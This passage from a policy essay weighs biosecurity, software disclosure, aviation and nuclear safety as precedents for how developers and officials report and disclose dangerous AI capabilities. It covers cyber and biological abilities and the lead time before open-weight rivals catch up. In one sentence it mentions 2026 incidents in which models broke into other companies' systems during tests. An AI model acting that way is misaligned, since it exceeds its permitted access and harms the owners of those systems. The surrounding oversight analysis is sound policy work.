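The figures come from different tests, so they do not show a steady trend. In AISI's own cyber tests, however, the gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. About nine months passed between Fouchier's speech in Malta and the publication of his paper. If officials argued for that long about an AI model, another developer might publish the weights of a comparable one before they finished. A 90-day review, the target for the new American board on pathogen research, would use up almost all of the shortest lead in the table.

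A lead gained through a large jump in capability may last longer. AISI cautions that its figures do not predict whether open-weight developers will match the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tests. The assessment also shows that officials can learn something about a foreign model without a report from its developer. However, they usually have to wait for the model's release, and a domestic reporting law cannot make a foreign company delay it.

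Biological oversight's short deadlines for reporting unexpected results and missing vials suit AI well, but its long deliberations do not, except perhaps when a jump in capability is so large that competitors will need many months to match it. For most models, officials should start warning defenders while they are still reviewing the report.

### Software security, aviation or nuclear safety instead

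Software security, which some people prefer as a precedent, has a working system for warning those who can fix a problem. That system suits AI models that find flaws in code, and parts of it suit biology. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) applies similar rules to people who find a way around the screening of DNA orders, who should not publish the weakness before a patch exists or set a deadline that the developer cannot meet. These rules work because someone can repair a screening tool. Nobody can repair the human immune system in the same way, so a fixed publication date makes less sense when a model can help design a virus.

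Aviation is a more useful precedent for reporting accidents and near misses. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and by doing so they can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. A similar arrangement would suit incidents like those in 2026, when models broke into other companies' systems during tests. But aviation safety relies on a long record of flights in similar aircraft, and a new AI ability may have no such record. Airlines can also share most safety lessons openly, because few of those lessons would help an attacker.

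The case for using nuclear safety as a precedent starts with the scale of the possible harm and the scarcity of the materials. Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider biology a closer match, because nuclear work needs rare, closely monitored materials and a large government effort, whereas companies and even individual researchers can build language models. They were writing partly about small models that are cheap to reproduce. Frontier training needs large numbers of chips, which inspectors could count, so the nuclear comparison fits building the most powerful models better than they suggest. It fits copying them badly, because someone who steals a nuclear design still needs uranium, while stolen weights are the whole model.

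Shevlane and Dafoe advise AI researchers to draw on several fields, because each field's practices rest on assumptions about who can fix a problem and how quickly. Developers should choose which practices to follow for each ability separately, even within one model. If a model can find software flaws and also help novices grow viruses, its developer could give software vendors the usual 90 days or so to repair the flaws before publishing them. The developer should send the biological results to officials and give DNA suppliers the information they need to improve their screening, without setting a date for publishing the methods.
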